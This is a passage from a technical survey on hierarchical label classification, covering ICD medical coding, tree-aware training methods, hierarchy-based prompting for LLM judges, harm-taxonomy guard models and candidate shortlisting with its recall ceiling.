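The free-form agent's advantage over CodeSeeker may not come from its flexible order of steps. The agent could also search ICD's separate index of external causes, and its prompt told it to add cause and place codes to injuries. Removing that instruction made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.2's F1 on common codes fell from 0.322 to 0.091. Removing all the tools cut Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on common codes from 0.280 to 0.050. Even with the tools, 66% to 86% of the codes the agents missed, depending on the type of code, never appeared in their search results. Agents that found the right base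 code rarely chose the wrong final character.

Because PLM-ICD is strong on common codes and the agents on rare ones, Yock and colleagues gave the agents PLM-ICD's suggestions as an extra tool. On the 150-note test, this improved GPT-5.2's results on rare codes but worsened Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude Opus 4.6 made 31% fewer index searches and spent more of its effort checking the suggestions, which seldom include rare codes. For injuries and external causes, the suggestions lowered both models' scores on rare and uncommon codes and did not raise their scores on common ones.

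## Training a classifier to use the hierarchy

A disease code with five training examples may have a parent category with thousands. A model that also learns the parent could use those thousands of examples to recognize the general kind of disease, then use the five to learn what distinguishes the code from others under that parent. The same approach could work for a rare harm such as arson, which might share the parent category "property crime" with theft and vandalism.

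In medical coding, training a classifier to use the code hierarchy improves accuracy slightly. On the full list of codes in MIMIC-III, it typically adds 0.5 to 1 point of macro-F1. Published gains are often larger because researchers tend to add a better loss function or the text of the code descriptions at the same time.

### Four ways to put a tree into training

*Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (2026) reports that most automated medical coders that use the ICD tree use it only to shape what the model learns. They still score every code directly instead of moving down the tree.

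The simplest method adds a loss term for each level. Chen, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Taxonomy and LLMs for Improved Multimodal Hierarchical Classification*, use this form:

loss = (1/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ πᵢ × CE(yᵢⱼ, ŷᵢⱼ)

Here j runs over the m training texts and i over the levels of the tree. The correct label for text j at level i is yᵢⱼ, the model's predicted probabilities are ŷᵢⱼ, and the weight πᵢ sets how much level i counts. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is −log of the probability the model gave that label. When several labels can apply, CE is a sum of binary cross-entropies, one per label.

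Adding a loss term for the parent category penalizes a model less for confusing two categories that share a parent than for confusing two that don't. Suppose a model gives arson a probability of 0.1 for a text about arson. A flat loss is 2.30 however the model distributes the remaining probability. With a parent term of equal weight, the loss is 2.53 if the model gave the parent category, property crime, a probability of 0.8, but 3.91 if it gave property crime 0.2.

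In a second method, sibling categories share parameters. The vector for arson can be the sum of a vector for property crime and a small correction specific to arson. If the training data has 900 texts about theft, 95 about vandalism and 5 about arson, the classifier learns the shared vector from all 1,000 and has to learn only the correction (fire, fuel, ignition) from the five arson texts. The theft and vandalism texts don't help it learn that correction, so if five examples are too few, the arson detector will also respond to vandalism.

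Even a flat model shares some of this evidence across labels, because they usually use the same text encoder. The encoder already learns to represent damage and loss from texts about theft and vandalism. The tree adds only the information that arson belongs with theft and vandalism, which may be one reason the gains are small.

Graph and hyperbolic embeddings are a third method. A graph embedding builds each label's vector partly from the labels linked to it, such as its parent. Hyperbolic embeddings place the labels in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth, so a large tree fits into a few dimensions with little distortion. HyperCore, a medical coding system from 2020, combined hyperbolic embeddings with a graph of codes that occur together.

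The fourth method is a curriculum, in which the model learns the broad categories first and the leaves last.

### HiCu, step by step

*HiCu* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest of these algorithms. It combines a curriculum with shared starting values and hyperbolic embeddings, and works with several kinds of text encoder.

HiCu first arranges the ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III into a tree with five levels. The top two levels are ranges, such as 680–709 for skin diseases and, within it, 680–686 for skin infections. The third level has whole-number codes, such as 680 for carbuncles and furuncles, and the fourth and fifth have codes with one and two decimal places. If a code ends above level five, HiCu copies it down to that level.

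Training then takes five rounds. In the first, the model learns to predict only the broadest ranges. Like PLM-ICD, it has a query vector for each label, which determines which words in the note receive attention. At the start of the next round, the encoder keeps what it has learned, and each new label receives a copy of its parent's query vector:

q(child) = q(parent)

When the model starts training on the code for a rare skin infection, it therefore already attends to words that indicate skin infections in general. Ren and colleagues argue that a rare code ends up near similar codes as long as one of its ancestors is frequent. However, HiCu does not copy the weights that turn the selected words into a score, so the model still has to learn those from the code's few examples.

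Copying gives all siblings the same starting point, although they may differ a good deal. Type II diabetes has separate codes for complications such as kidney disease and eye disease, for instance. HiCu corrects for this with hyperbolic embeddings that it trains on the tree beforehand:

q̂(c) = q(c) + f(e(c))

e(c) is the embedding of code c, which reflects its position in the tree, and f is a learned layer that converts the embedding to the right size. The model uses the corrected vector q̂ to read the note.

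With an encoder called MultiResCNN, the model trains for 2, 3, 5 and 10 passes through the data on the first four levels and up to 50 on the fifth. The finished model predicts only the codes at level five.

### How much of HiCu's gain comes from the tree

Ren and colleagues added the components one at a time and averaged each result over ten training runs. For each code, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random note with that code above a random note without it. The table gives the average over codes.

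| Version of MultiResCNN | Full list: AUC | Full list: macro-F1 | Full list: micro-F1 | 50 codes: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat training | 91.2 | 8.6 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| With parents first | 93.8 | 8.9 | 56.4 | not reported |
| With hyperbolic correction as well | 94.7 | 9.2 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| With asymmetric loss as well | 93.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 65.3 |

On the full list, macro-F1 rose by 2.8 points, or about a third. The two components that use the tree account for 0.6 of those points, and the asymmetric loss, which does not use the tree, accounts for 2.2. Ren and colleagues did not test the new loss without the tree, so it is unclear whether it would have done as well alone.

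The asymmetric loss addresses the imbalance between correct and incorrect codes, which makes rare codes hard to learn. An average note in the dataset has about 16 correct codes and 8,906 incorrect ones. The loss subtracts a margin, 0.05 on the full list, from the predicted probability of each incorrect code and ignores the code if the result is zero or less. Notes without a rare code therefore stop lowering its predicted probability once it is below 5%.

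This may explain why the tree raised AUC by 3.5 points but hardly changed macro-F1. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the notes, whereas F1 depends on which probabilities pass a threshold. With the tree, the model probably ranked the right notes higher for rare codes but still gave them probabilities too low to assign the code. Macro-F1 is also low because about 46% of the codes never occur in the test set.

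Ren and colleagues conclude that HiCu helps most when the label set is large. This is true of the complete method, but the results for the tree components alone are mixed. With MultiResCNN, the tree components raised macro-F1 by a relative 7% on the full list and 4% on 50 codes. With another encoder, RAC, the relative gain was larger on 50 codes (13%, from 56.0 to 63.1) than on the full list (6%, from 7.9 to 8.4).

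The large gain on 50 codes is odd, because the levels of that smaller tree have nearly the same number of labels, which leaves little hierarchy to learn from. The early rounds may help partly because they add training. Training on a tree of the same shape, with the codes placed under random parents, would have tested this, but *HiCu* doesn't include that control.

### Earlier and later medical systems

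*HieNet* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a coder with a component that encodes each code's description together with those of its parent and children, and adds the code's position in the tree. Without this component, macro-F1 on the full list of codes fell from 9.3 to 8.3. The drop can't all be attributed to the tree, because removing the component probably removed the descriptions as well. Removing a different component, which tracks the codes that occur together, lowered macro-F1 almost as much, to 8.4.

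*A Novel ICD Coding Method Based on Associated and Hierarchical Code Description Distillation* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) comes closer to separating the effect of the tree from the effect of the descriptions. During training, the method moves the representation of a note closer to the descriptions of its correct codes and further from the descriptions of those codes' siblings. In one note about a patient whose blood count fell after a procedure, the original model focused on phrases such as "initial hematocrit" and "transfusion", which suggest anaemia of some kind. With the new training, it also picked out "bleed", which distinguishes anaemia due to blood loss from its siblings.

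On 50 codes, the complete method had a macro-F1 of 68.5. Removing the push away from siblings lowered it to 67.9, and removing the pull towards the correct descriptions lowered it to 68.0. The tree and the descriptions therefore each added only about half a point. On the full list, adding the complete method to the same base model raised macro-F1 only from 10.3 to 10.4.

Training a classifier to separate sibling labels makes sense in ICD, where two siblings seldom apply to the same patient, but it could cause errors in a harm taxonomy. If Llama Guard 4's S2 category had separate leaves for financial and cyber crimes, instructions for a ransomware attack would belong under both, and training the model to treat siblings as mutually exclusive would teach it to omit one of the two labels.

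### Better answers about parents

Tree-based training can improve a model's answers about parent categories far more than those about leaves. *Hi-OPD* (2026) demonstrates this with a system that finds objects in aerial images by name. After flat training, the system's average precision was 47.6 for specific objects but 3.8 for their parent categories. Flat training can teach a model to treat a parent's name as wrong for an object that belongs to that parent.

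The researchers first stopped counting such answers as wrong, which raised the parent score to 17.3. They then counted every label on the path from leaf to root as correct, which raised it to 33.1. A final step, which discouraged the model from scoring a leaf above its parent, left the parent score unchanged. The leaf score ended at 48.2, a gain of 0.6. These changes help little if an operator needs only the leaves, but they are more useful if the operator wants the model to answer at either level, for example to report "property crime" when it can't tell arson from vandalism.

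Chen and colleagues also tried to make the parent and leaf predictions agree. Their model predicts the parent first, then multiplies each leaf's raw score by the probability of its parent. In their worked example, the parent level gives jewellery a probability of 0.9 and fruit 0.1. A flat classifier would choose apple, which has the highest raw score, with a probability of 0.49. The adjusted classifier chooses pearl, with a probability of 0.34. The adjustment corrects the leaf if the parent is right, but introduces an error if the parent is wrong. It also doesn't guarantee agreement, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability raises it.

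They tested this layer on eight models that use text and images to classify food products into 4 parent categories and 40 leaf categories. The parent and leaf answers agreed more often in seven models, and leaf accuracy also rose in seven. The share of products with every level correct fell in two models.

These results need some caution because the published figures contradict each other. OpenFlamingo without the new layer is reported to get every level right for 54.6% of products, but to give levels that agree with each other for only 49.0%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because levels that are all correct also agree with each other.

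### Switching three levels on and off

*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests which levels of the tree are useful. Its models take the ICD diagnosis codes already in a patient's record as input, instead of assigning codes to notes. The two tasks are to predict whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days and whether the next visit will be an emergency.

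Thukral and colleagues used two kinds of model, HICD-BERT and HICD-Graph. HICD-BERT groups codes by their first one, two or three characters and adds a vector for each group a code belongs to. For example, S72.001A, a type of broken thigh bone, belongs to the groups S, S7 and S72. HICD-Graph links each code to its official chapter and block, and to a group of codes with the same first two characters. Each model has three levels that can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The table shows the AUC for each combination.

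| Levels in use | Return, BERT | Return, Graph | Emergency, BERT | Emergency, Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6808 | 0.6992 | 0.7682 | 0.7495 |
| Coarse | 0.6858 | 0.7086 | 0.7848 | 0.7538 |
| Middle | 0.6811 | 0.7079 | 0.7698 | 0.7555 |
| Fine | 0.6921 | 0.7086 | 0.7941 | 0.7556 |
| Coarse and middle | 0.6863 | 0.7105 | 0.7838 | 0.7557 |
| Coarse and fine | 0.6918 | 0.7097 | 0.7924 | 0.7557 |
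| Middle and fine | 0.6917 | 0.7113 | 0.7903 | 0.7577 |
| All three | 0.6923 | 0.7114 | 0.7917 | 0.7567 |

Using the tree significantly improved AUC in 26 of the 28 comparisons against training without it, but the best combinations gained only 0.01 to 0.03. Macro-F1 fell in four of the 28, all with HICD-BERT. In that model, the fine level alone did about as well as all three levels, so the broader groups added almost nothing to grouping each code with its closest relatives. HICD-Graph gained a little from using more than one level, although its middle and fine groups overlap heavily.

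Thukral and colleagues also tested the models on records from other hospitals, retraining only the final classifier. HICD-Graph kept its advantage in six of the seven combinations of levels (AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.587 with all three), while HICD-BERT kept its advantage only with the coarse level alone. The benefit of the same tree can therefore depend on how the model represents it.

### Language models that contradict themselves across levels

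General language models have read a great deal about common hierarchies, so they might seem to need no such training. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, found that open models often fail to apply what they have learned. They asked models to name the category of an object at each level of a tree, with four options per question. A model passed only if it was right at every level:

consistent accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ [answer for item i at level j is correct]

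The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so one mistake makes the product zero. On photographs of animals, Qwen2.5-VL-72B named the species correctly 54.2% of the time but got the entire path right only 35.7%.

Poor image recognition was only part of the problem. In a text-only version, the question named the leaf category and asked for its parents in the hierarchy. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the full path right for 63.9% of bird species. If its errors were independent across levels, that would mean about 86% accuracy on each of the three levels above the species.

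Tan and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the model's internal representations of plant names. The classifiers recovered each plant's path through the hierarchy almost perfectly from the deeper layers, so the model encodes the hierarchy but does not reliably use it to answer. However, the classifiers were given the correct answers in training, so their success shows only that the information is recoverable.

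Fine-tuning on questions about plants raised text-only consistency from 64.2% to 84.9% for plants and from 52.1% to 65.6% for a broad tree of animals, but only from 63.9% to 66.2% for birds. The benefit to other trees was uneven, so a guard trained on one company's harm tree may need further training to answer consistently on another.

The weakness doesn't apply to every model, since GPT-4o scored between 97% and 99% on the text-only questions about three biological trees. But it scored only 42.3% on a tree of manufactured objects. You can look up a bird's family in a reference book, but how to group objects is partly a matter of convention. Harm trees are probably more like the object tree, since each company chooses its own parent categories and can put extortion under violence, fraud or threats.

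The experiments used single-answer questions about things, not judgments about harm, and they don't estimate how often a judge would miss a violation. They do suggest that an operator who asks a judge for the parent and the leaf separately shouldn't expect the answers to be consistent. If the judge returns the leaf, ordinary software can look up the parent without error.

### Guard models

No developer of a guard model appears to have published a comparison of training with and without the harm tree. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a guard for Chinese text with 31 narrow harms in 5 groups. The full training method raised the largest version's overall F1 from 78.9 to 89.8, but those experiments varied the generated data and how the generator learns, not the use of the groups. Nandwana and colleagues likewise tested the effects of synthetic data, written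 rationales and varied input formats on Roblox's guard.

Some developers use the hierarchy only to collect data, as Stepanov and Smechov did with Opir's three levels. The dataset in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, has 55 narrow categories under 15 parents. Its developers searched for varied examples of the narrow categories but kept only the parents as labels.

The training loss for the streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes closest to a hierarchical loss. It sums a risk-level loss and a category loss, but drops the category term when the correct risk level is "safe". In effect, the risk level is the parent and the harm categories are its leaves. Because safe texts never train the category part, its output means little unless the predicted risk level is "unsafe" or "controversial".

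*GLiGuard* tests the same two levels, but when the classifier makes its decision rather than during training. Letting a harm category override a "safe" verdict raised macro-F1 from 88.9 to 91.0 on one set of harmful replies. It lowered macro-F1 by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three other sets, partly because the classifier flagged harmless text as harmful, and the average stayed at 82.7.

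## Using the hierarchy in the prompt or as a series of choices

A judge not trained on a harm tree can still use one if the operator writes the tree into the prompt. For the version of Llama Guard 4's policy in which Non-Violent Crimes has six leaves, a leaves-only prompt lists all 19 leaves by name, including "Property" and "Cyber". A full-path prompt lists the same 19 options with the parent in front, as in "Non-Violent Crimes > Property". A level-by-level prompt uses top-down classification, so the judge sees those six leaves only if it first picks Non-Violent Crimes.

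In published experiments, including the parent categories in the prompt has sometimes improved classification a great deal, but making a capable model choose a parent category before showing it the leaf categories has often made classification worse.

### How errors multiply

To reach the right leaf from the top, a judge has to choose correctly at every level:

P(right leaf) = P(level 1 right) × P(level 2 right, given level 1) × P(level 3 right, given levels 1 and 2)

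A judge that works down a three-level hierarchy and is right 90% of the time at each level finds the right leaf only 73% of the time. To match a judge that chooses among all the leaves at once and is right 80% of the time, it would need to be right about 93% of the time at each level. Top-down classification therefore improves accuracy only if the small choices are much easier than the large one.

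The judge can't correct an early mistake because later prompts contain only the children of the parent it chose. Suppose a judge limited to one category files the threatening letter to the neighbours under Hate. It never sees the leaves under Non-Violent Crimes, so it can't return "Personal", however well it recognizes threats. The whole procedure therefore can't be more accurate than its first choice.

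### The three prompts compared

*Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) tested all three prompts on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One test used 1,800 Amazon product reviews and a tree with 6, 62 and 309 categories at its three levels. The other used 1,800 abstracts from Web of Science, a database of research papers, with 7 fields and 136 topics. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

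| Prompt | Reviews: level 1 | Level 2, given level 1 | Level 3, given level 2 | Reviews: leaf | Abstracts: leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | 0.637 | 0.561 | 0.720 | 0.257 | 0.393 |
| Full paths | 0.817 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.401 |
| Level by level | 0.847 | 0.680 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.405 |

For the leaves-only prompt, the product rule gives 0.637 × 0.561 × 0.720 = 0.257, which matches the reported leaf accuracy. The model chose only a leaf, and Yoshimura and Kashima then looked up that leaf's parents. The top-level accuracy of 0.637 therefore means that 36% of the model's answers fell in the wrong top-level category.

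The rule also gives close to the reported score for the level-by-level prompt (0.434 against 0.436), but for full paths it gives 0.459, noticeably less than the reported 0.491. This is probably because the model wrote out a whole path and each level was scored separately, so a path with the right leaf under a wrong parent would still count as correct at the leaf level.

### Naming the parents or narrowing the choice

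On the reviews, including each leaf's parent categories in the prompt improved accuracy more than narrowing the choice level by level. The full-path prompt nearly doubled the accuracy of the leaves-only prompt, although it also offered all 309 leaves at once and was two and a half times as long (3,354 tokens on average, against 1,337). The level-by-level prompts were far shorter but improved accuracy less. They were slightly more accurate than the full-path prompt at the top level but less accurate at the levels below.

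The prompts that narrowed the list may have done worse than those that showed the paths because they listed the child categories without naming the parent, so the model again had to interpret each name on its own. A prompt that both narrowed the list and showed the paths might have done better than either, but Yoshimura and Kashima didn't test one.

Many leaf names in the Amazon tree are unclear without their parent categories. *KG-HTC* (Zang, Zgrzendek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that could fit either "dishwashing" or "cleansers". "Cleansers" is under "bath body" in the tree, so it covers products for washing the body. Similarly, the leaves "doors" and "houses" refer to dog doors and dog houses.

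Topics in Web of Science, such as "Alzheimer's Disease" and "network security", are clear without their parent field. This probably explains why the three prompts performed almost equally there, differing by at most about 22 of 1,800 abstracts. Choosing level by level lowered field accuracy from 0.677 to 0.616 but raised topic accuracy when the field was right from 0.581 to 0.652, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

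Leaf names in a harm taxonomy can be as ambiguous as "cleansers". If Llama Guard 4's weapons crimes became a leaf called "Weapons", a judge might put a question about making a bomb in that leaf instead of in the policy's separate category for Indiscriminate Weapons. Including the full path in the prompt would help a little. A name that is clear on its own, such as "Illegal firearm sales", would probably help more if it covered everything in the leaf, and it would keep the prompt short.

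Adding worked examples did not make up for leaving out the parents' names. With 20 labelled reviews in the prompt, leaves-only accuracy rose to 0.392, still lower than full-path accuracy without examples. Accuracy rose to 0.532 with full paths and 0.490 level by level. Without examples, the level-by-level prompts used the fewest tokens, at 511 per review, but with 20 examples they used the most, at 6,473, because each call needs its own examples.

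These results come from one small, old model, and the labels are products and research topics rather than harms. Each text had exactly one correct path through the hierarchy, and there were no "safe" texts that fell outside every category. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a current model.

In the closest parallel, Zang and colleagues classified Amazon reviews with an even older model, GPT-3.5. Its leaf macro-F1 was 0.129 when the prompt gave only the labels at each level. Adding the whole tree to the prompt as paths gave 0.431 on a sample of the reviews. That version also narrowed the options at each level, so the paths may not account for the entire gain.

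### When the parent is harder to recognize than the leaf

Broad categories aren't always easier to recognize than narrow ones, although top-down classification assumes they are. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to identify logical fallacies from a list of 232, with one test statement for each. In the level-by-level version, the models first decided whether the fallacy was formal or informal, then chose one of four or five groups, such as "Irrelevance" or "Insufficiency", and finally chose the fallacy itself.

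When the models classified level by level, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 44.0% to 25.9% for GPT-4o and from 43.5% to 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most errors occurred at the middle level. The level-by-level score was somewhat stricter because it required the right answer at all three levels, but the drop is large. Recognizing an appeal to fear may be easier than deciding whether its main fault is irrelevance or insufficient evidence.

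The same problem can be more severe with images. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain list of labels with a tree of questions that leads to a single label. GPT-4o identified 91.5% of handwritten digits from the list but only 34.6% through the tree, which begins by sorting digits by how many loops they have. The tree did worse for all three models on all four datasets, by 3.9 to 65.1 points.

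The models often had the knowledge needed to answer the tree's questions. GPT-4o answered them 9.5 points more accurately when it was given the object's name instead of the picture. In a small trial, adding the list of final labels to every question changed its accuracy by between −5 and +4 points, so missing information about the lower levels of the tree doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

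Mesabah and colleagues also found that questions dividing the labels more evenly tended to get less accurate answers, although the link was weak. An even split narrows the list fastest, but a harm tree probably benefits more from parent categories that are easy to recognize. "Sexual content" is a safer first branch than "harm to society", because almost any harm could count as harm to society.

### Code-review comments and the size of the model

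Classifying in two steps can help smaller models even when it hurts a larger one. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, sorted 1,828 comments that programmers made on each other's code. Their taxonomy has 5 groups and 17 categories, such as "Naming Convention" and "Logical", and the prompts defined every option. The table shows F1 averaged over the categories, weighted by frequency, with both the comment and the code in the prompt.

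| Model | One step | Two steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2-7B | 19.2 | 29.2 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3-8B | 21.9 | 32.0 | +10.1 |
| Qwen 2-72B | 34.9 | 40.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 38.7 | 40.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 46.2 | 42.8 | −3.4 |

Models that handled the full list better gained less from splitting the choice into two steps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that 17 definitions at once overload the smaller models, whereas the largest can compare them all. The largest model made most of its errors in the first step, where it chose the right group for only 54.8% of comments. Its final accuracy could not have exceeded that figure even with a perfect second step. It was 43.6%, which means that the model chose the right category about 80% of the time once it had the right group. Some of those choices were automatic, because two of the groups, which together hold 30% of the comments,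 contain only one category each.

*Evolve* (2026), which describes a system that helps small language models store and reuse knowledge, reports the opposite result. The system's designers tried a two-level taxonomy but went back to a flat list of 42 subjects because models with 2 to 7 billion parameters chose more reliably from it. Subjects such as Physics and Chemistry hardly need definitions, so the flat list may have been easier to read than the code-review prompt.

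Current judges are stronger than any model in the code-review test, so they would probably gain little from classifying in two steps with a list of 17 categories. Two steps may still help with much longer lists, since dividing 21,000 image labels into groups raised the accuracy of even Claude Opus 4.5.

### Searching several branches of ICD

Most medical records need several codes from different chapters, so Boyle and colleagues designed a search that follows every relevant branch instead of a single path. They give a language model the doctor's note and the descriptions of all the ICD chapters, and the model checks the note for a mention of each one. For every chapter it accepts, it does the same with the blocks inside that chapter, then with the categories inside each accepted block, and so on until only assignable codes remain. The model can reach the common cold, for example, only if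 it first accepts the parent category, acute upper respiratory infections.

They tested the search on 250 Spanish case notes, translated into English, with 1,767 different codes among them. The table compares the search with the trained coder PLM-ICD and with GPT-4 given a single prompt to act as a clinical coder, without a list of codes.

| System | Micro-recall | Micro-precision | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
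|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.213 | 0.225 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 0.242 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 0.331 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.225 |

Tree search had the best macro-F1 and the worst micro-F1, so it did relatively better on rare codes than on common ones. Its lead over PLM-ICD on macro-F1 was small, and PLM-ICD was trained on American hospital records rather than notes like these. The comparison with the single prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the tree either, because only the tree search gave GPT-4 the codes' descriptions.

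Following several branches reduces the compounding of errors across levels but doesn't eliminate it, because the model must still accept every ancestor of a correct code. GPT-4 found 83.5% of the correct chapters, 50.1% of the correct blocks and 40.1% of the correct categories. Most of the loss therefore came at the second level, before the model had to separate similar diseases. Later agents that search ICD's index have a similar weakness, because they can't submit a code that their searches never return.

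Wrong branches also accumulate down the hierarchy, with precision falling from 67.7% for chapters to 32.1% for blocks and 20.1% for categories. In the final answers, GPT-4 assigned more than ten wrong codes for every right one. For one patient, it returned codes for mononucleosis both with and without complications. Boyle and colleagues suggest enforcing ICD's rules on mutually exclusive codes and writing a different prompt for each level.

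A harm judge that must list every violation would also have to follow several branches, since the letter to the neighbours breaks rules under two of them. It could produce false alarms in the same way, because each parent category it wrongly accepts gives it another set of leaf categories that it might wrongly accept.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

Even when a text has only one right label, a judge can keep more than one parent category before choosing a leaf. Suppose it picks the right parent for 80% of texts and the right leaf for 85% of those, so it labels 68% of all texts correctly. If the right parent is among its top two choices for 95% of texts, the operator can show it the children of both. This improves overall accuracy if the judge picks the right leaf from the longer list for more than about 72% of the texts whose right parent is in the top two.

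Another remedy is to add "none of these" to each list of children. A judge that has entered the wrong branch can then reject every option, and the software can send it to its next-best parent. Ye and colleagues included "None" in every group of image labels, but their prompt also urged the model to name the most likely object, because models tend to choose "None" too often. Their method checks every group, so it doesn't depend on an early choice of branch, but it needs more computation. With 1,000 labels in groups of ten, the first round alone takes 100 calls, while a tree with ten branches at each level needs three. Even with the calls running in parallel, the method took 1.91 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for the full list.

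Letting the judge revise earlier answers may achieve little. In the fallacy experiment, the models could do this at both later levels but rarely did. They usually chose the option that best fitted the branch they were already in. An explicit check may work better. *HCRE* (2026) uses a language model to classify how two people, places or organizations are related, and has the model verify its choice at each level before moving down. At every level of the tree, this raised accuracy and reduced the share of errors inherited from an earlier level.

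An operator can also reintroduce options from other branches. At each lower level, Zang and colleagues show the model the chosen parent's children and labels from anywhere in the tree that resemble the text (40 at the third level of the Amazon tree). They also include the retrieved labels' paths. Compared with showing the whole tree, this raised macro-F1 on the Amazon leaves from 0.431 to 0.462, but lowered it at the top level from 0.926 to 0.901. A shortlist that ignores the tree removes the choice of branch altogether.

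Wang and colleagues instead gave the models a chart of fallacies that are easy to confuse and step-by-step tests for each fallacy. When a model initially matched a statement to a fallacy, it had to check the ones easily confused with it before answering. Accuracy rose to 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.8% for GPT-4o, all higher than with the flat list. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers built the chart from the models' earlier mistakes on the same test statements.

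### When the first choice is whether a text is harmful

If the top level of a hierarchy separates harmful from harmless text, an error there can let a harmful text through. In *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) trained three small classifiers to work in sequence on English tweets. The first predicts whether a tweet is offensive. If it is labeled offensive, the second predicts whether the insult has a target, and the third classifies the target as an individual, a group or something else.

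The sequence of classifiers labeled 71.7% of 1,321 tweets correctly at every level. Ren and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the errors to the first classifier, whose mistakes no later step can correct. That share looks low, because the first classifier's macro-F1 of about 0.77 suggests that it misjudged roughly a fifth of all tweets, which would be well over half of the errors. The 19.6% may count only the offensive tweets that the first classifier labeled harmless.

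The three classifiers scored 1.4, 7.1 and 0.7 points of macro-F1 higher than a single model trained to predict all the levels together. However, each classifier was tested only on tweets that truly belonged at its level, so the scores leave out the mistakes that one classifier would pass to the next. Each design was also trained only once.

An operator can avoid relying on the first answer by running the category step on every text and letting a harm category override a "safe" verdict. GLiGuard's developers tried this approach, which adds some false alarms.

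## Shortlisting candidate labels

Shortlisting, or candidate retrieval, uses a search step to compare the text with every label in the taxonomy and pick a few likely ones. This avoids the risk of taking a wrong branch in a tree. Only the shortlisted labels go into the judge's prompt, so it stays short however large the taxonomy is, but the judge can't return a label that the search missed.

### How retrieve-and-rerank works

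The usual method, retrieve-and-rerank, has four steps. The operator first writes a description of each label, often with synonyms. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector that represents its meaning. The operator has to do this only once for each version of the taxonomy.

When a text arrives, the same model turns it into a vector x, and the software compares x with the vector v of each label. A common measure is cosine similarity:

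sim(x, v) = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software keeps the k labels with the highest similarity. A language model is then given the text and the descriptions of those k labels, and chooses among the labels.

The search is fast because it encodes the text and the labels separately, but this makes it poor at fine distinctions. A question about how investigators recognize arson may lie close to the label "Arson" because they share a topic. A model that processes the question and the label's definition together can classify the question as breaking no rule.

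Some systems search by counting shared words instead, and others train a classifier to propose the candidates.

### The recall ceiling

Suppose a test set contains P correct label assignments and the shortlist keeps a share r of them. The judge can find at most rP, so its recall can't exceed r. In the best case it accepts all of those labels and no wrong ones. It then has rP true positives, no false positives and (1 − r)P misses, which gives the highest possible F1:

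F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) ≤ 2rP / (2rP + (1 − r)P) = 2r / (1 + r)

Kumar (2026) proves this limit for micro-F1 in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*. The limit for macro-F1 is the average of 2rᵢ/(1 + rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of label i's correct assignments that the shortlist keeps.

The table below also gives the highest possible exact-match rate for texts with six correct labels, which is about the average in *SafePyramid*. This rate is r⁶, assuming the shortlist omits each correct label independently.

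| Shortlist recall | Highest possible F1 | Highest possible exact match, six labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 2% |
| 80% | 89% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% |
| 95% | 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 94% |

A shortlist that seems good enough for a high F1 can therefore make complete answers impossible for many texts. A shortlist can also lose many rare labels and still have a high overall r. In the earlier example, 10 common codes have 100 correct notes each and 20 rare codes have one each. If a shortlist keeps 95% of the common assignments but only half of the rare ones, r is 94% and micro-F1 can still reach 0.97, but macro-F1 can't exceed 0.66.

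Kumar's test on European Union legal documents shows how low the ceiling can be. Each document had an average of 5.3 correct labels out of 100, and an embedding model cut the list to 32. The shortlist kept 31.2% of the correct labels, so the ceiling was

2 × 0.312 / (1 + 0.312) = 0.476

or just over 47%. Picking 32 of the 100 labels at random would have kept about 32% of the correct ones, so the search was no better than chance.

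The methods that used this shortlist without task-specific training had micro-F1 scores of 8% to 12%. Accepting all 32 labels for every document would score about 9%, since fewer than two of them are correct on average. The judges, all small models, therefore barely improved on the poor shortlist. They did no better on a set of scientific abstracts where they were given all 54 labels, so a good shortlist might not have helped. SetFit, a method that learns from a few labelled examples per label, scored 39.7% on the legal documents.

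### Choosing a code for a short diagnosis

*Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools* (Kwan, 2024) describes Retrieve-Rank, a system that finds the 15 ICD codes closest to a diagnosis and has GPT-3.5 choose one. Retrieve-Rank coded all 100 test diagnoses correctly, while GPT-3.5 without the list got 6% right.

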